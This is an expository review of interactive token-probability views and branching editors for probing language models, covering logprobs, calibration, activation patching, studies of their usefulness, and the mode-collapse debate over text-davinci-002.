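# Interactive editors and token-probability views for probing language models

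## What a researcher sees and changes in an interactive session

A language model writes text one word at a time. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, then picks one, adds it, and repeats. Interactive editors and token-probability views colour each word of an answer by how probable it was, list the likely alternatives, and let the user change a word and rerun the model from that point. Some also display the numbers inside the model and let the user alter them.

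The tools come from different fields. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents one for studying how models write program code. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes one for humanities scholars who want to read two models' answers side by side, and *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for annotators who correct a model's answers to make training data. The basic operations are much the same in all three, and a researcher who wants to know why a model wrote a particular sentence can use any of them.

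### From scores to a token

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. For the text so far, the model computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, then at temperature 1 their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 28.5, gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the logits double before the exponential is taken, so the gaps between them widen.

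| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log-probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.88 |
| B | 2 | 0.26 | −1.35 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | −3.35 | 0.002 |

The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the top token every time. Raising the temperature makes lower-ranked tokens more likely, though sometimes by less than users expect. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first word of answers to maths problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The twentieth-ranked candidate had a mean probability of 0.000013 at temperature 1 and only about 0.0018 at temperature 2.

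Most programming interfaces return the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or logprob. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the passage's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Some tools show the negative of the logprob, called surprisal.

Entropy describes all the candidate tokens at one position rather than the token that was generated. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, which gives entropy in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and one bit when two tokens share it equally. The three-token example has an entropy of 1.03 bits at temperature 1 and 0.55 bits at temperature 0.5.

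The screen shows these quantities as colours and pop-up lists. Berry gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question about an essay by Italo Calvino. At the 26th token, Gemini's choice had a probability of 11.76%, with an entropy of 2.315 bits, while GPT-4o's had a probability of 49.27%, with an entropy of 1.567 bits. Berry interprets this as the two models being unequally uncertain at the same moment, but that reading is shaky. LLMbench counted 281 positions at which the two answers had different tokens, and GPT-4o's whole answer was only 287 tokens long, so by the 26th token the models were almost certainly continuing different sentences. The gap in the figures may therefore reflect the different contexts as much as the different models. A clean comparison would have both models score the same text.

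### Inside a single run

Such scoring takes little compute because of how the model is built. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets beginners look inside open models. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. At each position, a layer reads the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Through attention, a layer can also fetch information from earlier positions, but not from later ones.

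After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits. The final vector is the sum of the separate components' contributions, according to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. This is why researchers can hope to trace a prediction back to particular parts of the model.

The model computes logits at every position in a text, so a single pass over a finished document produces the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Yang and colleagues use this in onPanda, where a user can paste in text by any author and get the current model's probability for every token with one request. They suggest it as a way to tell whether a faulty answer came from the model or from an error in the surrounding software. People who know models only as chatbots can easily miss that models make predictions at every position. When Lincroft and colleagues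 ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, confusion about mid-sentence predictions took up much of the session.

### Read, guess, change, rerun

With these tools, the researcher repeatedly reads the display, guesses what is going on, changes one thing, runs the model again and compares the results.

In a typical change, shown by Yang and colleagues, an annotator reading a model's answer stops at the word "triangles", opens the list of the twenty most probable candidates and clicks "shapes". The tool deletes everything after that point and has the model continue from the corrected text. Text placed at the start of a model's reply like this is called a prefill, and the model continues from it as it would from its own words. An investigator, unlike an annotator, also needs the original answer, because the evidence comes from comparing the two. TokenScope keeps both. When Esmaeili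 replaced "return" with "print" in a sorting function that a model had written, the tool stored the shared beginning and the two continuations as branches of one tree.

Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. Lincroft and colleagues note that a stray space at the end of a prompt can change which token comes next. Because of sampling, two runs of an unedited text will usually differ too, so a researcher cannot tell from a single rerun whether the edit or chance changed the output.

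The workshop suggests that newcomers get stuck when they try to test whether a behaviour is general. Nine of the ten participants who finished it found signs of potentially interesting behaviour with their own prompts, but they had much more trouble designing a set of trials for such a test. One was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". The sample was tiny, and the students worked in a programming notebook without a graphical editor, but a better display seems unlikely to remove this difficulty.

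### Likelihood, influence and computation

A researcher looking at an odd answer may want to know what the model was likely to say, what influenced the answer, or how the model computed it. Evidence about one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence about another, so the researcher has to work out which question each finding from an interactive tool addresses.

PatchLens illustrates token probabilities, prompt edits and activation patching with one example. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continues with "Rome". A list of candidate tokens and their probabilities shows only how likely "Rome" was. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" changes the answer to "Paris", which shows that the building's name influenced it. Neither result shows where in the model the name has this effect. To investigate that, Lincroft and colleagues used activation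 patching. They copied one activation at layer 20 from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, which then also ended in "Paris". They conclude only that the activation at that site was enough to switch the answer for this pair of prompts, and that the information may well be in other places too.

Some toolmakers are less careful about what they claim. Columbia University presents *TokenProbe*, an undated web page, as showing "how language models think", but the page displays only predictions, probabilities and alternative tokens, all of which concern likelihood.

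TokenScope computes an "attention mass" for each token, which is the average attention it receives from later tokens. Attention weights show where the model fetched information from, but that information may not affect what the model writes, so Esmaeili is mistaken to describe attention mass as how much the token continues to influence later decisions. To test influence, a researcher can use the tool's other feature to replace the token and let the model continue.

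### Three levels of access

Which of the questions a researcher can pursue depends on what the model's owner allows.

With the lowest level of access, a researcher can only send a prompt and read the reply. They can estimate how likely a reply is by sending the prompt many times and counting how often that reply appears, and they can test the influence of any part of the prompt by changing it and counting again. They cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

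When an interface also returns token probabilities and lets the researcher edit the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, the researcher can see the exact probability of the next token. They can also change a word halfway through an answer to test how the model's own words, as well as the prompt's, influence what follows. onPanda requires only these two features for its basic loop. The researcher still can't see the model's internal computation. An edit that changes the outcome shows that the word mattered, but many different internal computations could have produced the same change.

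Researchers can investigate that question only with access to the model's activations. Reading an activation, for instance with a lens method that translates it into words, shows what information is present at that point. Changing it, by patching or by removing a component's contribution (ablation), shows whether the model uses that information. In practice, this requires open models and special software. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that reads and sets activations in the same way across more than fifty model variants and checks on loading whether an intervention affects the output at all. This check matters because an update to a widely used software library changed the form in which the layers of Qwen and Llama models return their activations, which silently introduced bugs into many interpretability experiments. A researcher whose intervention never took effect would see an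 unchanged answer and could easily conclude that the component did not matter.

In work on auditing, Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access, which allows everything, and call anything in between "grey-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories, so it groups a view of log-probabilities with a limited view of activations. This grouping may be sensible for negotiating with a company, since both are partial disclosures. But it hides a large difference from someone investigating a particular answer, because log-probabilities cannot show how the model arrived at it.

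### What a probability saves, and where the saving stops

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model would begin its reply with "No", and the true probability is 0.05. With text alone, the researcher runs the model n times and counts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a proportion, the typical size of its random error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

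Setting p to 0.05 and the standard error to 0.01 gives n = 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, which is 475 runs. An interface that returns probabilities gives the probability in one pass, with no sampling error. Sampling rarer tokens with the same relative precision takes more runs, about 1.9 million for a probability of 0.000013.

Researchers need to be careful even with exact probabilities. Interfaces often return only the top candidates (onPanda asks for twenty by default), so a rare token may be missing from the list. The same answer can also start with different tokens, so when Dumas's library tracks the answer "London", it adds up the probabilities of the possible first tokens with and without a leading space.

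The saving depends on the answer being the next token. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every piece of reasoning it might have written, each weighted by its own probability:

P(answer) = Σ over all reasonings r of P(r) × P(answer given r)

When a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning texts that could precede it. Two plausible tokens at each of 200 positions already give more than 10⁶⁰ texts, so nobody can compute the sum. Miller therefore recommends repeated sampling for these answers and next-token probabilities when the answer comes first. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, calls answers that follow a chain of thought "path dependent".

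Kim and No found that the probability of an early token can be a poor guide to whether a long answer ends up correct. They forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to open its solutions to school maths problems with its first-choice token, which had a mean probability of 0.653, and then with its twentieth choice, at 0.000013. The solutions were correct 87.69% of the time with the first choice and 85.41% with the twentieth. A display would have coloured the twentieth choice deep red, although it lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. The result is an average over fairly easy problems and does not show that every improbable token is harmless. Kim and No also tested the base version of another model, Gemma4-31B, which had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and found that its accuracy did fall when the opening token ranked lower.

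First tokens can mislead even in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter favoured by the first-token probabilities with the answer that models trained to follow instructions then wrote, and found that the two were badly mismatched. The authors consider the method especially doubtful for sensitive topics, on which a model may well refuse to answer.

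For a long answer, then, the researcher has to go back to counting outcomes over repeated runs, each of which generates a whole answer instead of a token. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the runs agree, unless that temperature is itself the object of study, because on a true-or-false question it turns a 51% leaning into certainty. Testing an edit takes twice as many runs, since both versions need their own. If the model reaches some conclusion about half the time, a hundred runs of each version leave a standard error of about seven percentage points on the difference between them, so a real shift of ten points could easily look like chance.

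## Colouring text by token probability: what it did for readers and programmers

Counting outcomes over hundreds of runs is slow, so a session usually begins with a quicker step, a single pass over a finished text that colours each token by its probability. Two experiments have tested whether this colouring helps people. It helped readers tell machine-written text from human text, but it did not help programmers find mistakes in generated code.

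### Spotting machine-written text in 2019

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a tool that runs any passage through a small language model, by default a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At each position, the model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability, and the tool finds the rank of the word that actually appears there. It colours words in the top 10 green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple.

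The method relies on human writers using unlikely words more freely than the text generators of the time, which drew mostly on the top of the ranking because sampling from the bottom made the text incoherent. In a comparison of 50 articles from each of six sources, the human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generated ones. A simple classifier using only the share of words in each colour reached an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a score puts a random pair, one generated and one human text, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier using the average probability of the words reached only 0.71, though that figure varied a lot between test splits. Rank may work better because it allows for positions where many words would fit. A word with a probability of 2% can be the model's top-ranked word at the start of a sentence but a very odd choice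 in the middle of a set phrase.

In the test with readers, 35 students in a language-processing class judged five texts without colours, took a short tutorial, and then judged five more with colours, under a 90-second limit. Each set held two paragraphs from the New York Times, two by GPT-2 and one by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting on local sports and elections. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

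The gain is large, but an unknown part of it may come from practice and teaching, because every student saw the coloured texts second, after a tutorial with one human and one generated example. The students' starting accuracy was also low. Three of the five texts in each set were machine-generated, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%.

This result is now out of date. *DeepTrust* (2022), a paper on retrieving financial information, reported that GLTR did worse on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT, another early model. The method needs a scoring model whose predictions resemble the generator's, and training a plain text predictor to be an assistant changes its probabilities. Gehrmann and colleagues also noted that if the generator was continuing a hidden prompt, a detector without that prompt computes the wrong probabilities. Nearly all chatbot text now answers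 a prompt that its readers never see. In 2026, a mostly green page therefore shows that the words rank high under GPT-2, but this is weak evidence about who wrote them.

### Looking for mistakes in code

GLTR's readers wanted to know about likelihood, specifically whether the words came from the top of some model's ranking, but a programmer checking generated code wants to know where it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether token probabilities help programmers find those errors in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

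The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python exercises, each with a faulty solution that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. Every programmer did one exercise with the plain solution, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens likely to need editing. The researchers randomized the order and the pairing of exercises with highlights. They had identified the tokens likely to need editing by having nine other programmers repair the same solutions, six to each, and marking every token that at least four of the six had changed. They then chose the probability threshold so that both methods would highlight about the same amount of text. The threshold was 0.694, so even a token with a probability of two in three was highlighted as uncertain.

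| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over a plain display. Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, but their speed advantage over the plain display was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably made the speed differences look smaller, because it cut off 70% of attempts with the plain display and the probability-based highlights, but only 44% with the edit-based highlights.

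The programmers hardly reacted to the probability highlights. They left 73.9% of those tokens unchanged with highlighting and 76.8% without it. The figures for the edit-based highlights were 35.3% and 53.5%. One participant said of the probability highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The two methods marked different places in Codex's solutions. In one exercise, Codex had to convert a number to base 7, and its code was correct except that it appended an extra "0" to every output. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0", while the probability-based method highlighted "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. Probabilities tend to be low where the code begins a new statement, test or loop, or introduces a variable name, because a programmer could reasonably continue in many ways there.

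Conversely, a serious mistake can have a high probability. Another solution contained the keyword "end", which Python does not have, but the probability display did not highlight it. That solution is recognisably written in Ruby, which uses "end" to close blocks, so "end" was a likely continuation once the model had started writing Ruby.

The comparison favours the edit-based highlights, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code. A tool for new code would have to predict edits from records of other programmers' work, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, and would surely be less accurate. For token-probability views, the important finding is that highlighting by probability brought no benefit, though this was tested with only thirty people, one old model and one threshold. Still, the reason for it is not specific to Codex, since any language model spreads its probability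 where several continuations are acceptable.

### One idea, several wordings

The same spreading affects answers in ordinary language. Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. If "computer" is the right answer to a multiple-choice question and "PC" isn't listed, "PC" still takes probability away from "computer", and a wrong option can get the highest probability of those listed.

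*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a measure of the loss. For a question x with listed answers ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all wordings of ℓ, including ℓ itself:

SFC = Σ over ℓ of [ P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x) ]

Nobody can list every wording, but adding all the unlisted probability to the second-place option tests whether the missing wordings could change the order. Suppose option A has a probability of 0.55, option B has 0.30, and all text outside the listed options has 0.15. Even if all of that 0.15 were synonyms of B, B would reach only 0.45, so A would still lead. With 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.30 elsewhere, the missing synonyms could put B ahead.

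Researchers have several ways around this problem. Holtzman and colleagues adjust each option's score for how likely that option already is in that kind of task, so that phrases don't win merely by being common. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, has the model answer on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5, and compares the surprisal of the digits, which leaves little room for synonyms. For free text, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers, use a second model to reduce each to a short form, and count the results, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. This is the most general solution, but it needs repeated runs, and token probabilities were attractive because they avoided those.

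A coloured display doesn't apply these corrections, so it can show "PC" in red even where the model was almost certain to mention a computer by some name.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Readers also tend to take a high probability as a sign that the statement is correct. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by probability and averages the gap between hit rate and mean probability, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

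ECE = Σ over b of (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − mean probability_b |

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, are rather well calibrated by this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to their training. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it puts 70% on its top answer. Shifting some probability away from the top answer on all those questions would improve its predictions of text. Training favours such improvements, so it is likely to have made a correction this simple. The argument applies only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. By this argument, base models should lose their calibration when they reason in writing first, and models trained further for other goals need not be calibrated at all. In tests on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered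 directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three small open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. Calibration error was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons. The clearest case is Mistral-7B on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Its accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.7%, but the tuned model put far more probability on its top answers. The entropy of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.33, and its calibration error rose from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points. In other cases the increase was small. For Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions, the error rose only from 8.0 to 8.5 points.

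Miscalibration comes partly from what developers reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess is always worth trying. The chat format also contributes. Instruction-tuned models show more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this effect as a basic mechanism of miscalibration. Someone who pastes text into a tool to score it should therefore pay attention to whose turn it goes into.

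Post-training can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model based on its own token-level confidence. The method improved calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. Calibration is therefore something to check for each model and task.

Even when a model is poorly calibrated, a token probability still gives the exact chance that the model will write an answer, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right.

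An alternative is to have the model state its confidence in words. In Proskurina and colleagues' small models, the stated confidence was never better calibrated than the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in newer commercial models: when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 graded summaries, stated confidence held up better than a log-probability score on the more subjective criteria. However, the best-performing prompt also warned the model against overconfidence and had it argue both sides first. The log-probability method did neither, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage came from the stated confidence itself or from these additions.

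### When almost every value is near 0 or 1

Strong concentration causes a further problem for displays. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions with "yes" or "no". They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict and computed the share of "yes":

p(YES) = P(yes tokens) ÷ [ P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens) ]

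Depending on the model and the problem set, between 68% and 96% of these values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The lowest figure was for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder problems. It had got nearly half of those problems wrong, so its verdicts looked certain far more often than its accuracy justified.

A colour scale from 0 to 1 would show such values in two shades, but the small differences among them still carry information. In the six combinations of model and problem set, p(YES) ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87. For Qwen2.5 7B on school maths, the word "yes" or "no" alone had an AUC of 0.58, while the probability behind it had 0.87. One remedy is to display log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.9999 into 9.2. This keeps the values in the same order and makes their differences easier to see, but it doesn't improve their calibration.

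Gulati and Wunder also checked two technical details that could have distorted the measure. A careless rule for collecting "no" tokens matched 765 entries in one model's vocabulary, including "November", but a strict rule gave almost the same results. Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens, as commercial interfaces do, made almost no difference because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among them.

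The final probability leaves out some of what the model has computed. The two researchers trained a classifier on activations from the same judging pass. When only 5% of the solutions could be reviewed, the classifier caught 48.7% of Gemma 3 12B's errors on school maths, compared with 26.3% for p(YES). Its smallest advantage across the six settings was 1.3 percentage points. The classifier also needed thousands of solutions with known correctness, and when the researchers applied it to the problem set it had not been trained on, p(YES) beat it in five of six cases.

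### TokenScope

Esmaeili's TokenScope, from July 2026, colours generated code from red for the least probable tokens, through orange and dark yellow, to black for the most probable. It also plots several measures along the text. One is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable candidates, which is 0.71 − 0.26 = 0.45 in the three-token example from the previous section. Another is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal over a whole passage.

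Its main addition is a parser that recognises the structure of Python code, so the tool can average its measures over an expression, a statement, a line or a whole block. A programmer then sees one value for a loop instead of thirty for its tokens. This could reduce the clutter that annoyed participants in the 2023 experiment, who saw highlights on every second or third line. Averaging would do little to reveal an error like the superfluous "0", since it makes a single token even harder to see. The parser can also fail on code that is incomplete or syntactically wrong, which is often the code that most needs checking.

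Esmaeili reports no test with users, so the claim that TokenScope helps practitioners find fragile regions of code is untested. Its colours show token probability, which did not help the programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. Unlike those programmers, TokenScope's users can click on a red token to see its leading alternatives. If these are other names for the same variable, the colour probably reflects an arbitrary choice of name. If they are different comparison operators, the program's behaviour may depend on which one the model wrote, and the user can test this by having the model continue from an alternative.

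## Branching editors and the tokens that decide an answer

A programmer using TokenScope can click on a red token and have the model continue from an alternative, which forks the text. Branching editors are built around this step. They keep every generated continuation in a tree, with the shared beginning at the root, and the user can return to any point and start another branch. The first such editor was a tool for writing fiction. Researchers later used the same procedure to measure which tokens change a model's final answer.

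### Growing the tree

In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) presented Loom, an editor for writing with OpenAI's GPT-3. Each node of a Loom tree holds a passage of text. When the user selects a node and asks for a number of continuations, the program samples them from the model and attaches them as children. Loom's uses include exploring the branches of a story and stringing together the best passages, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a collection of essays on language models.

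The instructions in the public code for socketteer's *loom* describe several features that also suit an investigation. A user can split a passage in two, swap a token for the model's next candidate, and save an edited passage alongside the original for comparison.

Loom samples its children, so it tends to miss unlikely continuations. A continuation with a probability of 2% has an 18% chance of appearing among ten children. *logitloom* (2025), a browser tool, instead builds its tree from the lists of candidate tokens that a programming interface returns. The user sets the depth of the tree in tokens and the maximum number of children per node. A tree with b children at every node and a depth of d has bᵈ end points, so three children and a depth of ten give 59,049. Another setting, Top P, keeps the most likely children until their combined probability reaches a threshold. For three candidates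 with probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, a threshold of 90% would keep the first two. The instructions advise a lower threshold for base models, which spread their probability over more branches.

Each node shows the probability of its token, and multiplying these values along a path gives the path's probability. For example, tokens at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.27. In what Reynolds and McDonell call adaptive branching, this cumulative probability determines where the tree splits. After ten tokens at 0.99 the product is still 0.90, so a split there would mostly produce copies of the same text, whereas three tokens at 0.5 reduce it to 0.125.

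To follow one branch in logitloom, the user can expand the tree in place from that node or click "add to prefill", which copies the token and everything before it into the start of the model's reply. The user can edit this text before running the model again. With chat models, the tool therefore needs an interface that both returns logprobs and accepts a prefill. The instructions also warn that some characters take up several tokens. When the tool sends these back to the model as escape codes, the model continues with strange codes of its own, so the editor can cause an odd branch.

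Loom can also draw the tree as stacked blocks whose heights show the probabilities of the paths. When the user clicks on a block, the program enlarges it to fill the plot, which amounts to dividing by the probability of that branch:

P(path | branch) = P(path) ÷ P(branch)

If a branch has a probability of 0.04 and one path inside it has 0.03, that path fills three quarters of the enlarged plot. This helps readers see what the model does after a rare beginning, but anyone who forgets the plot is enlarged could mistake the path for the model's usual behaviour.

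A tree of top candidates can leave out most of what a model might write. *First Cloth*, a personal web page from June 2026, records a session in which GPT-4's base model produced two continuations of one story. The five most probable first tokens had logprobs from −1.88 to −3.58. Their probabilities add up to about 36%, so nearly two thirds of the probability lay outside the displayed list. One of the two continuations began with a token that was not on that list.

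### A model that kept giving the same answer

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous researcher janus, used token colours and block plots to study text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply every time, even at temperature 1. The reply was that there was no one answer to the question. OpenAI's web interface coloured most of the reply green, and many tokens had probabilities above 99%. Davinci, an older model not trained to follow instructions, gave varied replies.

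Other prompts had similar results. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. Depending on the wording, text-davinci-002 gave its top number a probability of about 10% to 70%. A person asked for a random number might also have favourites, so janus tried prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die. The model still favoured one number, usually the highest. Its probabilities became fairly even only when the prompt imitated a Python session.

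Raising the temperature did not restore the variety in the model's replies. It should have done so if, as some readers suggested, the model was simply behaving as if its temperature were too low. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the replies soon became incoherent, though they were still leading to the same answer until a nonsense token derailed them. The gap between the most likely word and the other sensible words was too wide for any temperature to produce those words without also producing nonsense.

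In the most telling test, janus changed a word or inserted a sentence in the reply and had the model continue at temperature 0. After an inserted claim that some people naively take "mere shadows to be substance", the model still ended with the same sentence as before, word for word, saying that it was up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Further edits did lead to a different ending, with the tokens still mostly green. The edits showed that many different paths led to the same ending, while high probabilities along one path would have shown only that this path was likely.

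### The wrong cause

At first, janus suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned from OpenAI's training examples to answer controversial questions without offending anyone. That could not explain the number 97, or a story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA in which the narrator kept walking out soon after the beginning. So janus attributed the behavior to the training method and originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have people compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This explanation seemed reasonable because training for a high score rewards a model for settling on whatever scores best.

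But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus reported discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. OpenAI then published a description of its methods. It had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model answers that its raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told a commenter on the correction that those model answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might still have acquired its sameness from RLHF by imitating their answers.

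OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, so it offered a test of this. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reported that the model did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the trained models. However, two of the prompts imitated a programming session, a setting in which janus had already found text-davinci-002's choices fairly even. The follow-up also ran the lawyer story on davinci, and the narrator left in six of ten continuations. The low temperature of 0.3 makes any model favour its most likely ending, but the results suggest that the prompt itself made an early exit likely.

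The follow-up does not settle the cause either, because OpenAI's models differed in both training data and method, and outsiders could see neither. One commenter suggested training several models on known data by different methods, which would be the proper experiment. The probabilities had established exactly how text-davinci-002 behaved on these prompts, and the correction did not change that finding. But different training histories can produce the same probabilities, so the finding could not explain how the model came to behave that way.

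Another commenter doubted that the follow-up had measured the right thing. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had told janus about a model that the company had trained too hard for positive sentiment. Its stories all ended at a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each next word and still always reach the wedding. Its entropy at each token would look normal, so a researcher would have to compare where the texts end up to detect this kind of sameness.

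### Likely tokens and decisive tokens

Suppose a model has written half an answer and two tokens could come next. The first has a probability of 0.9, and 80% of the continuations after it reach answer X. Its rival has a probability of 0.1, and only 10% of the continuations after it reach X. Before the choice, the probability of X is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A token-probability view would show the token with probability 0.9 in a colour that marks it as likely. But if the program samples the rival token instead, the chance of X falls from 73% to 10%.

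Now suppose the two candidates are synonyms with a probability of 0.5 each, and 73% of the continuations after either one reach X. The overall probability of X is again 0.73, but now it stays the same whichever candidate is chosen. The entropy is 1 bit, versus 0.47 bits in the first case, so a display of entropy would highlight the harmless choice more strongly than the decisive one.

When the model writes the 0.9 token, the probability of X rises from 0.73 to 0.80. The increase of 0.07 is the rival token's probability, 0.1, times the difference in the probability of X between the two branches, 0.7. That difference can't exceed 1, so a token with probability p can change the probability of any answer by at most 1 − p, which is one percentage point for a token at 0.99.

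### Measuring the outcome at every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) made this calculation at every position of an answer. They used a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text and returns token probabilities. The model first wrote one answer, the base path, by always taking the most probable token. At each position in that path, they then forced each likely alternative, using at most ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 complete continuations from each forced token, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted the final answer from each continuation.

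Let R(s) be a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s reaches and a 0 for every other answer. The outcome distribution after token w at position t is:

o(t, w) = Σ over s of P(s | text before t, then w) × R(s)

Averaging over the possible tokens gives the outcome distribution at that position:

o(t) = Σ over w of P(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

In the example above, o(t, w) gives X a probability of 0.8 after one token and 0.1 after the other, and o(t) gives it 0.73.

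The first formula is correct if s runs over every possible continuation. In a random sample, likely continuations already appear more often, so the usual estimate is a plain count of the answers. Bigelow and colleagues describe weighting each sampled continuation by its probability, which would count that probability twice. The probabilities of long passages also differ enormously, so one or two of the 30 samples could dominate the result.

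To find sudden changes, the researchers reduced the outcome distribution at each position to its distance from the one at the start, summing over the possible answers k:

y(t) = √( Σ over k of [ oₖ(t) − oₖ(0) ]² )

A statistical model then divides this curve into segments, each with its own straight line, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. The researchers accepted that a curve had at least one break if that was more than nine times as probable as no break:

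P(one or more breaks | y) ÷ P(no break | y) > 9

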